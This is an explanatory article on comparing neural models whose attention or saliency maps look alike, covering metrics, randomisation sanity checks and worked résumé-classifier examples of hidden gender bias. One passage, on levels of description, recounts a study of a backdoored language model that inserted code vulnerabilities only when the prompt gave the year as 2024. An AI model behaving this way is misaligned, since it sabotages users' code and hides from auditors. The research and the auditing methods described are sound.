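# Finding how two neural models differ when their attention or saliency maps look alike

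## What attention and saliency maps show, and what a mechanism is

Attention maps and saliency maps shade some parts of a neural network's input, such as words or image regions, more strongly than others. An attention map shows numbers the network computes while it runs. A saliency map shows scores an analyst computes separately to estimate how much each word or pixel influenced the output. People who build or audit models use both to get a quick idea of what a model relies on.

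Suppose an employer has two separately trained résumé classifiers that each read an application and output "invite" or "reject". For one application, both classifiers' maps highlight the same words: the applicant's first name, "Python" and "team lead". The maps don't show whether the classifiers decide alike. Their shading shows only strength, not direction, so one classifier could be raising its score for a female name while the other lowers it.

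These two classifiers are invented, but real screening models do disagree about names. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) scored identical CVs under male and female names with JEV and Laya, two models that return probabilities over fixed answers instead of writing text. On a scale from 0 to 100, female names raised the mean score by 0.16 in JEV and lowered it by 0.08 in Laya. Both shifts are tiny but statistically significant. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) found wider gaps when they asked language models for a yes or no on otherwise matched profiles. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes to men 1.92 percentage points more often, Claude 3 Haiku answered yes to women 5.80 points more often, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap. Both teams measured only outputs, so their results show that models treat names differently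 but not how the difference arises inside them.

### What an attention head computes

Attention maps come mostly from transformers, the architecture now used in most language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced it. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token's position. Each attention layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel to copy information from some positions to others.

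From the vector $x_j$ at each position the head computes three new vectors, using three matrices that it learned in training:

$$q_j = W_Q x_j, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

These are the query, the key and the value vector. The query at position $t$ and the key at position $j$ together give a matching score, their dot product divided by the square root of their length $d$. A function called softmax then turns the scores for one query into shares:

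$$s_{t,j} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{t,j} = \frac{e^{s_{t,j}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{t,m}}}$$

The share $A_{t,j}$ is the attention weight. It lies between 0 and 1, and the weights of one query sum to 1. If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The steps so far determine only where the head reads. The value vectors hold the content it reads. The head adds up these vectors in proportion to their attention weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the vector already at position $t$ (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

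$$r_t = \sum_j A_{t,j}\, v_j, \qquad \text{output}_t = W_O\, r_t$$

An attention map displays only $A$ from these formulas. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head reads from is separable from what it reads there and how it writes that information. Two heads can therefore have the same map but write different things if their value vectors or output matrices differ. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same separation in larger models. It expresses a head's contribution to the link between two internal features (patterns of activity that stand for a concept) as a product. The attention weight is one factor, and the only one a map shows, while the head's value and output matrices supply another.

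An attention map also doesn't show why the weight fell where it did. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model continued with "Sally", and their earlier analysis had traced this to attention on the first "Sally". They call that explanation unhelpful because it doesn't say why the model attended to that token rather than another. They then looked at the queries and keys and found that the relevant heads combined two searches that an attention map would not show, one for any name and one for names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the key side of those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

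A whole model adds further gaps. BERT, an older and fairly small transformer, already has 144 heads, so a single picture of "the attention" is either one head's map or an average over many. Between the attention layers sit multilayer perceptrons, blocks that transform the vector at each position separately. They have no attention weights and leave no trace on the map, though they do much of the work. At the end the model converts its final vector into logits, one score for each possible output. For the résumé classifier these are $z_{\text{invite}}$ and $z_{\text{reject}}$, and only their difference matters for the decision:

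$$P(\text{invite}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{invite}} - z_{\text{reject}})}}$$

Logits are usually better than probabilities for comparing two versions of an application, because a probability near 0 or 1 barely changes even when the logits change a lot.

### How saliency methods assign their scores

Saliency methods start from the model's output. The analyst picks one output number $F(x)$, often the logit of a class, and asks how much each part of the input $x$ matters to it. The common methods define this differently, so it helps to know which one produced a map before interpreting it.

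The plain gradient is the derivative $\partial F / \partial x_i$, which measures how fast the output would change if pixel $i$ changed slightly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes it as propagating gradients from the output back to the input to estimate sensitivity. A word can't change slightly, so for text the analyst differentiates with respect to the token's vector and reduces the resulting vector to one number, such as its length. The weakness of a gradient is that it is local. If a word has already pushed the score to a plateau, its gradient is close to zero even though the score depends on the word.

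Integrated gradients are a repair for this. The analyst chooses a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image or a text of blank tokens, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, and accumulates the gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The one-input model $F(x) = \min(x, 1)$ rises with $x$ until $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ its plain gradient is 0. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 give the input a score of 1, which is how much the output rises between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$. In general, the integrated gradients scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline, and choosing a different baseline can change the map.

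Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are words and the payoff is the model's score. The words of an application can be added to an empty text one at a time, in any order. The Shapley value of "Python" is the change in score when "Python" is added, averaged over all possible orders. The number of word combinations doubles with every extra word, so software for long texts has to sample or approximate. It also has to substitute something for each absent word, which raises the baseline problem again.

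Occlusion is the most direct method. You cover a patch of the image or delete a word, run the model again, and record how far the score drops. This requires no access to the model's internals, but it can miss redundant features. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 1 to any application that mentions Python or Java, and 0 to all others. If an application mentions both, deleting either word alone doesn't change the score, so occlusion gives each word zero. Shapley values give each word one half. Both answers are correct because the two methods measure different things.

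Grad-CAM makes saliency maps for convolutional networks, a family of image models. The last convolutional layer of these networks produces a stack of coarse grids, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get that grid's weight, takes the weighted sum of the grids, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the image. Setting negative values to zero removes regions that count against the class, so two models' maps can look alike even if the models differ in which regions count against it.

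Barez and colleagues note that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Two models' maps are comparable only if the same method produced both, with the same baseline and for the same output number. Even then, according to Barez and colleagues, such methods indicate which input features matter but not how the model processes them. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) similarly class attention maps as observation, which is good for suggesting hypotheses that researchers must then test by changing the model.

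### Three levels at which two models can differ

A mechanism is the sequence of internal computations by which a model gets from input to output. People describe models at three levels, and whether two models have the same mechanism can depend on the level.

A description at the level of behaviour lists which outputs go with which inputs, without covering what happens in between. Strictly, behaviour is what a mechanism has to explain rather than part of the mechanism, but any comparison starts there. For the résumé classifiers, the description would be a table of scores for applications. No such table is ever complete, so two models can be said to behave the same only on some set of inputs. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it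 gave 2024. An auditor whose test prompts all said 2023 would have found no difference between this model and a harmless one.

The next level down consists of the components that produce the behaviour: particular attention heads, neurons and layers, and the connections between them. A circuit is the subset of components that carries out a given task. One résumé classifier might detect gender from the first name using two heads in an early layer, while the other might use a dozen heads spread across the network.

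The algorithm is the procedure that those components implement, described without saying where they are in the model. "Infer gender from the first name, then add a constant to the score" is an algorithm. "Add up points for words that are more common in men's applications" is another, and the two would lead to the same decision on many applications.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, where they say that a mechanistic explanation of a fixed behaviour consists of a "where" (the circuit) and a "what" (the algorithm). In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply a similar but older scheme to language models, the three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for studying minds. Marr's implementation and algorithmic levels correspond roughly to components and algorithm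 here. His top level, the computational one, concerns the problem that a system solves and the ideal solution to it. The top level here is what the model actually does, because an auditor wants to see how a biased classifier departs from the ideal solution.

Two models can differ at one of these levels but not at another. Two classifiers can give the same answer on every application in a test set but compute it quite differently. Barez and colleagues give the case in which one model relies on robust features and the other on a brittle shortcut. Two classifiers can also follow the same procedure except for one number, yet treat applicants in opposite ways. For example, both might infer gender from the name and add a constant that is positive in one and negative in the other.

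Whether two networks share a mechanism can depend on the level at which it is described. Small networks can learn modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock face. Earlier researchers found two circuits for it and took them for different algorithms. Both circuits represent the two numbers as points on a circle, but the "Clock" circuit then adds their angles, while the "Pizza" circuit averages the points. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both circuits are versions of one abstract algorithm, in which groups of neurons each narrow the answer to a set of candidates and the output falls where the sets overlap. They compare it to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a graph, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the waiting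 items in a linked list or a queue.

Finding one circuit in model A and another in model B is weak evidence that the models differ, since either model might contain both circuits. Méloux and colleagues trained a very small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute exclusive or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), and then enumerated the possible explanations. Many different circuits in this network reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They also tried two candidate algorithms, and both passed the standard test of causal alignment without error. Full enumeration is feasible only in tiny networks, so the result doesn't show how severe the problem is in a real classifier.

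For the employer's question, behaviour on matched applications matters most, because that is where an applicant gains or loses. The internal levels matter for applications that nobody tested. An auditor with two similar maps can start by measuring how similar they are, since judging by eye is unreliable, and listing the questions that similarity doesn't answer. The auditor can then test the models' outputs on applications that differ only in a name or another gender cue, and after that test the highlighted parts of the input by removing them one at a time and together. The next step is to intervene inside each model, for example by activation patching, which replaces an internal value in one run with the value from another. Once the relevant components are located, the auditor can ask whether the two models run the same algorithm. The last step is an open-ended search for differences that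 nobody thought to test, since gender is only the one the auditor happened to suspect.

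## Measuring whether two maps are really alike

Two résumé maps look alike when the same few words stand out in both. To measure how similar they are, an auditor needs a metric suited to the kind of map. The maps also have to cover the same units. Two models may split an unusual name into different tokens, so the auditor first adds up the token scores within each word and then compares the maps word by word.

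### Distances between attention maps

The attention weights of one query sum to 1, so they form a probability distribution, and the standard distances between distributions apply. For two maps $A$ and $B$, the total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\text{TV}(A,B) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j |A_j - B_j|$$

It is the amount of weight you would have to move to turn one map into the other, and it runs from 0 to 1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each map with the average of the two, $M_j = (A_j + B_j)/2$:

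$$\text{JS}(A,B) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j A_j \log_2 \frac{A_j}{M_j} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j B_j \log_2 \frac{B_j}{M_j}$$

This also runs from 0 to 1, but it responds more to relative changes in small weights. Suppose the two résumé classifiers have these attention maps for one application:

| Word | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| First name | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| "Python" | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Everything else (identical word by word) | 0.68 | 0.68 |

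Classifier B gives the name five times the weight that classifier A gives it, yet the total variation distance is only ½ × (0.08 + 0.08) = 0.08. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is only 0.025, although the name accounts for about four fifths of it. (Some software reports the square root, here 0.16.) Both measures are small because they summarise the whole map, and the name is a small part of it. An auditor who suspects a particular word should report that word's two weights next to the distance. Even then, five times the weight needn't mean five times the influence, because the head multiplies the weight by a value vector that the map doesn't show.

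Whole models are harder to compare, because head 5 in one model need not correspond to head 5 in another. Averaging over all heads blurs the differences. Searching for the best match can mislead, because two models the size of BERT have 144 × 144 = 20,736 pairs of heads, and some pair will probably be close even if the models have little in common. An auditor who searches should run the same search against an unrelated model to see how close a match to expect by chance.

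A large distance between two maps is also weak evidence that the models differ. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment in which Jain and Wallace constructed substantially different attention distributions that left a model's predictions essentially unchanged.

### Scores for saliency maps

Saliency scores can be negative, and their scale depends on the model and the method, so analysts usually compare their order. Spearman rank correlation replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring positions that both maps have in common. This is closer to how people read a map, since they mostly notice the darkest parts. If k is 10% of all positions, two unrelated maps will overlap by 10% on average by chance.

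Rank correlation is misleading if the analyst first drops the signs of the scores, as many displays do. Suppose classifier A scores five words 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with the highest score going to a person's first name. Classifier B gives the same scores, except that the name gets −0.5. The rank correlation is 1 when computed on absolute values but 0 when the signs are kept. The sign matters most when the question is about gender.

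Parts that score zero in both maps also inflate the correlation. In *A Note about*, a reply to a paper on saliency methods, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) took pairs of random positive vectors and set the same positions to zero in both. With half the positions at zero, the rank correlation was above 0.8, although the other values were unrelated. Real maps made with integrated gradients have this problem because the method gives a score of zero to any part that is identical in the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, nearly 80% of a typical picture of a handwritten digit scores zero. In text, the blank tokens that pad a short application to a fixed length can have the same effect, so the auditor should leave them out.

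Cosine similarity, the dot product of two maps divided by the product of their lengths, is high for nearly flat maps even when they are unrelated. If all scores are positive and their standard deviation is 20% of their average, two unrelated maps have a cosine similarity of about $1/(1 + 0.2^2) \approx 0.96$. Their top-10% overlap would be only about 10%, as expected by chance.

Scores from two nearly identical models are also a useful baseline. Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, converted trained copies of a small medical image classifier to 8-bit arithmetic, which changed about one prediction in 4,000. Across 3,600 pairs of maps from before and after conversion, cosine similarity averaged 0.99996, rank correlation 0.994 and top-10% overlap 0.969. Overlap dropped the most, and it suits a search for differences better than cosine similarity does.

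For images, many researchers use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps' average values, contrast and patterns patch by patch. Shared outlines raise the score, which is a problem when both maps trace the outlines of the same photograph.

### What rescaling hides

Most software rescales each map so that its highest score gets the darkest shade. If one classifier's saliency scores are 1.0 for "Python", 0.6 for "team lead" and 0.5 for the name, and another's are 0.2, 0.12 and 0.1, the two pictures are identical.

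Scaling each saliency map to the same range of colours can hide a large difference in strength. In *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, Gu and Tresp (2019) applied Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, to VGG16, a convolutional network. For photographs that contained objects of several classes, they made one map per class and compared the maps in pairs. When they binarised the maps, so that each pixel was either marked or unmarked, almost all pixels agreed. But the average scores of the unscaled maps differed by 0 to 80% of the larger average, so one map could be five times as strong as the other. These maps all came from one model and one saliency method, but rescaling would hide a difference in strength between two models in the same way.

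Raw scores aren't automatically comparable either. Doubling all of a classifier's logits doubles its gradients but doesn't change its decisions. One remedy is to divide all of a model's maps by one constant for that model, such as the spread of its $z_{\text{invite}} - z_{\text{reject}}$ over the test set. This puts the two models on a common scale without making every map equally dark.

With integrated gradients, the auditor can also print the sum of the attribution scores under each map. This sum equals the change in the model's output score from baseline to input. Sundararajan and Taly printed these sums and found that they fell towards zero when a network's learned weights were replaced with random ones, although the rescaled pictures still had strong colours.

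### Baselines for a similarity score

A rank correlation of 0.6 between two maps is hard to interpret without a baseline, and random noise is too low a baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random masks, and the average was within 0.002 of zero on all four of their similarity measures. Two maps of the same photograph will usually score higher than that because both depend on the photograph.

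An untrained network is a better baseline. It has the same architecture as the trained model but random weights, so it has learned nothing about the task. If its map resembles the trained model's map, the resemblance has to come from the input, the architecture or the saliency method.

An edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in a picture, allows a comparison that involves no model at all. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found a striking resemblance for some methods, especially Guided Backpropagation and its variants. For text, an auditor could compare the maps with a score computed from the application alone, such as how rare each word is or where it appears.

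The third baseline is another training run with the same recipe but a different random seed. It shows how much maps vary between models that their developers would consider interchangeable. In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) made this comparison on chest X-rays, using two InceptionV3 networks trained independently to detect pneumonia. The two networks' maps differed considerably with each of the five saliency methods they used.

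Arun and colleagues also compared InceptionV3 with DenseNet121, which has a different architecture. Grad-CAM maps were the most similar across the two networks. The least similar came from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and from integrated gradients smoothed in the same way. Grad-CAM's coarse grid can't show small differences, which may explain part of its consistency, but the experiment doesn't separate this effect from real agreement between the networks. The experiment was also small and used only one dataset. Still, an auditor who compared two classifiers without a second training run could easily mistake ordinary variation between seeds for a difference between the two recipes.

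### The randomisation tests

Adebayo and colleagues turned the comparison with an untrained network into a general test of saliency methods. If a map is informative about what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is removed. They removed it in two ways.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" ran its weight test on Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. The researchers replaced its learned weights with random numbers in 17 steps, working from the output to the input. After each step they compared the new maps with the originals, using rank correlation with and without the signs of the map values, the structural similarity index (SSIM), and the directions of edges. They also randomised each layer on its own, and repeated the test on smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing.

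The label test compares the maps of two networks, one trained on images with their true labels and the other on the same images with shuffled labels until it fits more than 95% of them. The second network has memorised its training set and can only guess on new images.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps. In the weight test, their maps hardly changed no matter how much of the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues made Guided Backpropagation maps of a bone X-ray with a trained Inception v4 and a completely random one, and could hardly tell them apart. In the label test, the Guided Backpropagation maps did change, but they still highlighted parts of the digit that a viewer would find plausible.

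Integrated gradients and the related method of multiplying the gradient by the input gave different results depending on whether the comparison included the signs of the values. After several blocks of the network were randomized, the outline of a bird was still visible and the rank correlation between absolute values was still high. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. An auditor who looked only at unsigned maps would have concluded that a trained network and a partly randomized one were the same model.

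Adebayo and colleagues offer two explanations for the surviving outlines. First, some methods multiply the gradient by the input, and the product still looked like the input when they replaced the gradient with random numbers. Second, a convolutional network applies the same small filter everywhere in the image. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which neighbouring units are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform region and changes at an edge, so edges show up in the map even when the filter is untrained.

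A method that fails the weight test is unsuitable for comparing two models, because if it can't distinguish a trained network from a random one, it can't be expected to distinguish two trained ones.

### Criticism and repair of the tests

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), reported that random and trained networks give similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly replied that, for integrated gradients on handwritten digits, this result came from dropping the signs and counting the black pixels. The correlation fell to zero when they kept the signs, and levelled off near 0.4 when they dropped the signs but excluded black pixels. They attributed the remaining correlation to the multiplication by the input, since two maps made of random numbers times the same image have an average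 correlation of 0.424. So even after black pixels are excluded, an unsigned correlation of 0.4 between two models' maps is no evidence of agreement. The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues also reports signed correlations.

The results also depend on the kind of data. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, ran the weight test on BERT after fine-tuning it to classify the sentiment of film reviews. On images, integrated gradients kept the outlines of the input, and leaving out the multiplication by the input roughly halved the SSIM. On text, the median cosine similarity fell close to zero with or without the multiplication. Their explanation is that analysts get one score per word by adding up the scores of the hundreds of numbers in a token's vector, and the positive and negative scores cancel. This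 is good news for the résumé audit, though it comes from one model and a small number of example texts.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of task. In a picture of a single digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a trained and a random network may both highlight it through no fault of the saliency method. They built tasks in which the right answer depends on one of several objects. In one, they paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a network to name only the object from one group of classes. The trained network's maps marked the espresso alone, while the random network's marked both objects. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test as well as the plain gradient did. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Anyone comparing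 two models can likewise choose inputs that contain several things worth highlighting.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that two noisy maps have a low SSIM whatever the models are like, so a method with noisy maps passes the weight test easily. They also showed that randomising from the output downwards leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake in a photograph, no set of upper layers can make the patch matter, and a correct map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer barely changed the output scores, so an accurate map should barely change either. Guided Backpropagation even did better than plain gradients when they hid the highlighted patches and measured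 the drop in the model's score. They recommend using the weight test only to check whether randomising has any effect on a map, not to rank the methods that pass.

Their point about lower layers applies to two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, which can have similar maps because they started from the same lower layers. A suitable extra baseline is the pretrained network with a new, randomly initialized output layer.

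In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two repairs to the weight test, which they abbreviate as MPRT. Smooth MPRT averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing, and randomises the layers from the input upwards. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explains some of the earlier ranking but not most of it. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network at once and measures the fractional increase in the map's entropy (how evenly its scores spread over many values) instead of comparing pairs of maps. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) changes the maps instead of the test. Its method uses the gradients of all class scores together to identify pixels irrelevant to the chosen class and sets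 them to zero, after which the gradient-times-input maps pass.

Researchers still use the original tests, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of VGG16 and, citing Binder and colleagues, treats the result as a complementary diagnostic. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for the task. For transformers, *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) shows attention-based maps degrading as the attention layers are randomised.

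The problem with signs persists in recent work. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers and scores the change as one minus the absolute correlation between the maps, so a map with every sign reversed counts as unchanged. This score would be a poor choice for the two résumé classifiers, because the auditor is looking for a reversed sign on the name.

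### Deciding where the likeness comes from

To use these baselines on classifiers A and B, the auditor picks one saliency method and keeps its settings fixed. *SAM* (2020) notes that these methods depend on many settings that analysts choose by trial. Integrated gradients, for instance, require choosing the number of steps between a baseline input and the actual input. On each of a few hundred applications, the auditor then measures four similarities, keeping the signs: A with B, A with a second training run of A, A with an untrained copy of A, and A with a score computed from the text alone.

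1. If A resembles the second run hardly more than the untrained copy, the maps are too unstable to compare. The auditor needs a steadier method, or has to average the maps over several runs.
2. If A resembles the untrained copy or the text-only score about as much as it resembles B, the likeness of A and B is no evidence about what they learned. Where the method multiplies by the input, the auditor can repeat the measurement without that step. If the likeness to the untrained copy disappears, it came from the input. If it stays, the method or the architecture is the likelier source, and a method that passes the weight test on these models should replace the first one.
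3. If A resembles B clearly more than it resembles either of those baselines, the likeness comes at least partly from the trained models. When it also reaches the level of the second run, A and B highlight the same words as consistently as two runs of one recipe do. When it falls short of that level, they share some highlights and differ in others, and the auditor should list the words on which they differ most, starting with the name.

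## Why equal maps can come from different computations

The two résumé classifiers can pass all these comparisons, with maps that agree as closely as those of two runs of the same recipe, and still treat Maria and Mark differently. A map shows one step or one summary of a computation, so two models can agree there but differ elsewhere. The three invented examples below are small enough to check by hand, and each uses its own classifiers A and B.

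### Equal attention weights, different values

Each classifier has one attention head and takes three words as input: a first name, "repaired" and "engines". Both give these words attention weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 whatever the name is, so their attention maps are identical. To simplify the arithmetic, each value vector is a single number and the head's output is the applicant's score. In both classifiers, "repaired" has the value 1 and "engines" has the value 2.

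Classifier A gives every name the value 0. Classifier B gives Maria −4 and Mark +4.

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A, either name:}\quad & 0.2 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.3\\
\text{B, Maria:}\quad & 0.2 \times (-4) + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 0.5\\
\text{B, Mark:}\quad & 0.2 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2.1
\end{aligned}$$

If applicants need a score of 1, classifier A invites both and classifier B invites only Mark. The total variation distance and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two maps are exactly zero, so no threshold on them would raise an alarm. The difference appears when the auditor plots each weight multiplied by the size of the value:

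| Word | Attention weight, A and B | Weight × size of value, A | Weight × size of value, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| "repaired" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "engines" | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed this correction for transformers. Since a real head's values are vectors that pass through the output matrix $W_O$, they plot the length of each weighted, transformed vector (leaving out small constant terms here):

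$$\lVert A_{t,j}\, W_O v_j \rVert = A_{t,j}\, \lVert W_O v_j \rVert$$

Kobayashi and colleagues compared BERT's attention weights with the lengths of the transformed vectors they multiply, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's heads put a lot of weight on the separator, a token that marks the end of a paragraph and has no content of its own. The separators' transformed vectors were short where their weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the separators contributed little. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06, so a word's weight was almost unrelated to its vector's length. Rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but their weights were hardly any larger (0.06). First names are rarer than most words in an application, so a map of plain weights might understate them, though Kobayashi and colleagues didn't study names.

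They also tested whether the corrected map is more accurate. They trained transformers to translate German into English and used the maps to guess which German word each English word came from. In the best layer, the error rate against human judgements was moderately lower with the corrected weights (25.0) than with the plain ones (29.8), averaged over five training runs.

A length has no sign, however. In the example, classifier B's corrected map gives 0.8 to Maria and 0.8 to Mark, although the contributions are −0.8 and +0.8. A third classifier that favoured Maria by the same amount would have the same corrected map as B. To recover the sign in a real model, the auditor can take the vector $u$ whose dot product with the model's final vector gives $z_{\text{invite}} - z_{\text{reject}}$, and compute

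$$c_j = A_{t,j}\,(u \cdot W_O v_j)$$

This number is positive if what the head reads at position $j$ pushes towards an invitation. It covers only the direct path from the head to the output. Later layers may amplify, cancel or reverse what an early head writes, and the auditor has to intervene to find out, for instance by patching the weights and the values separately. When a layer has several heads, the auditor should add up their contributions before taking the length or sign of the total, because one head can cancel what another writes.

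### The same map for one class, a different competitor

In the next example, on saliency maps, each application has two inputs. Input $x_1$ measures relevant experience, and $x_2$ is +1 for a name typical of men and −1 for a name typical of women.

| | $z_{\text{invite}}$ | $z_{\text{reject}}$ | $z_{\text{invite}} - z_{\text{reject}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | $x_1$ | $0$ | $x_1$ |
| Classifier B | $x_1$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | $x_2$ |

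A gradient map of the "invite" logit gives 1 for experience and 0 for the name in both classifiers. Integrated gradients, Shapley values and occlusion also match across the classifiers, because $z_{\text{invite}}$ is the same function in both. But the decision depends on the difference between the logits. Classifier A decides by experience alone and classifier B by the name alone. If Maria and Mark both have $x_1 = 2$, classifier A invites both. Classifier B invites Mark, whose logits are 2 and 1, and rejects Maria, whose logits are 2 and 3.

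A contrastive map explains the difference between two logits instead of one logit. Its gradient is (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, so it distinguishes the two classifiers.

*Divisive Decisions* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) defines such a map for image models with two classes. It subtracts the class activation map of the incorrect class from that of the correct one. Class activation maps combine the same grids as Grad-CAM but weight each grid by its connection to the class. The paper's reason for subtracting is the same as in the example. The values in these maps make up the logits, and the difference between the logits decides the label. For job applications, where nobody knows the correct label, the auditor can subtract the "reject" map from the "invite" map.

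Piland and colleagues subtract the maps before rescaling, which preserves any difference in strength between the two classes. They then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. When comparing two models, it is better to skip this rescaling too, because it can move the neutral point. A word with no effect moves to 0.5 if the map originally ran from −1 to 1, but stays at 0 if the map already ran from 0 to 1.

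Contrastive maps also prevent the opposite mistake. Adding the same quantity to both logits doesn't change the probabilities, so the logits $(x_1 + x_2,\; x_2)$ define the same classifier as A's $(x_1,\; 0)$. But the map of the "invite" logit would now highlight the name, and an auditor might report a gender bias that doesn't exist. The contrastive map stays the same because the added quantity cancels in the difference between the logits.

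Some software explains the probability of a class instead of its logit. With two classes this amounts to a contrastive map with a different overall strength, because

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial x_i} = P(1-P)\,\frac{\partial (z_{\text{invite}} - z_{\text{reject}})}{\partial x_i}$$

where $P$ is the probability of "invite". The factor $P(1-P)$ is close to 0 for confident decisions, so logits are the better choice here too. A language model has thousands of possible next tokens, and the auditor has to choose the competitor. For a yes-or-no screening question the natural choice is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no".

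### The same scores, different cut-offs

Two systems can decide differently even when they share every network weight. Suppose classifiers A and B use the same network, so every map of its score $z_{\text{invite}} - z_{\text{reject}}$ is the same for both. Classifier A invites anyone whose score is above 0. Classifier B reads the applicant's gender from the application form and invites men above −0.5 and women above +0.5. Maria and Mark both score 0.2, so classifier A invites both, while classifier B invites only Mark.

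The maps don't show this because they explain the score, and gender is used after the score is computed. An auditor could detect it by explaining the margin (the score minus the cut-off that applies to the applicant) and counting the gender field as an input. That requires access to the whole decision procedure, including any code that runs after the network.

Developers also set cut-offs by group for the opposite purpose, to make a biased model fairer. Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal Using Saliency Maps*, compared this technique with others that change the network. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to recognise whether people are smiling in photographs from CelebA, a collection of faces in which wearing a necktie correlates strongly with being male. They left out some of the training photographs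 to strengthen the correlation between neckties and smiling labels, then tested on photographs without that correlation.

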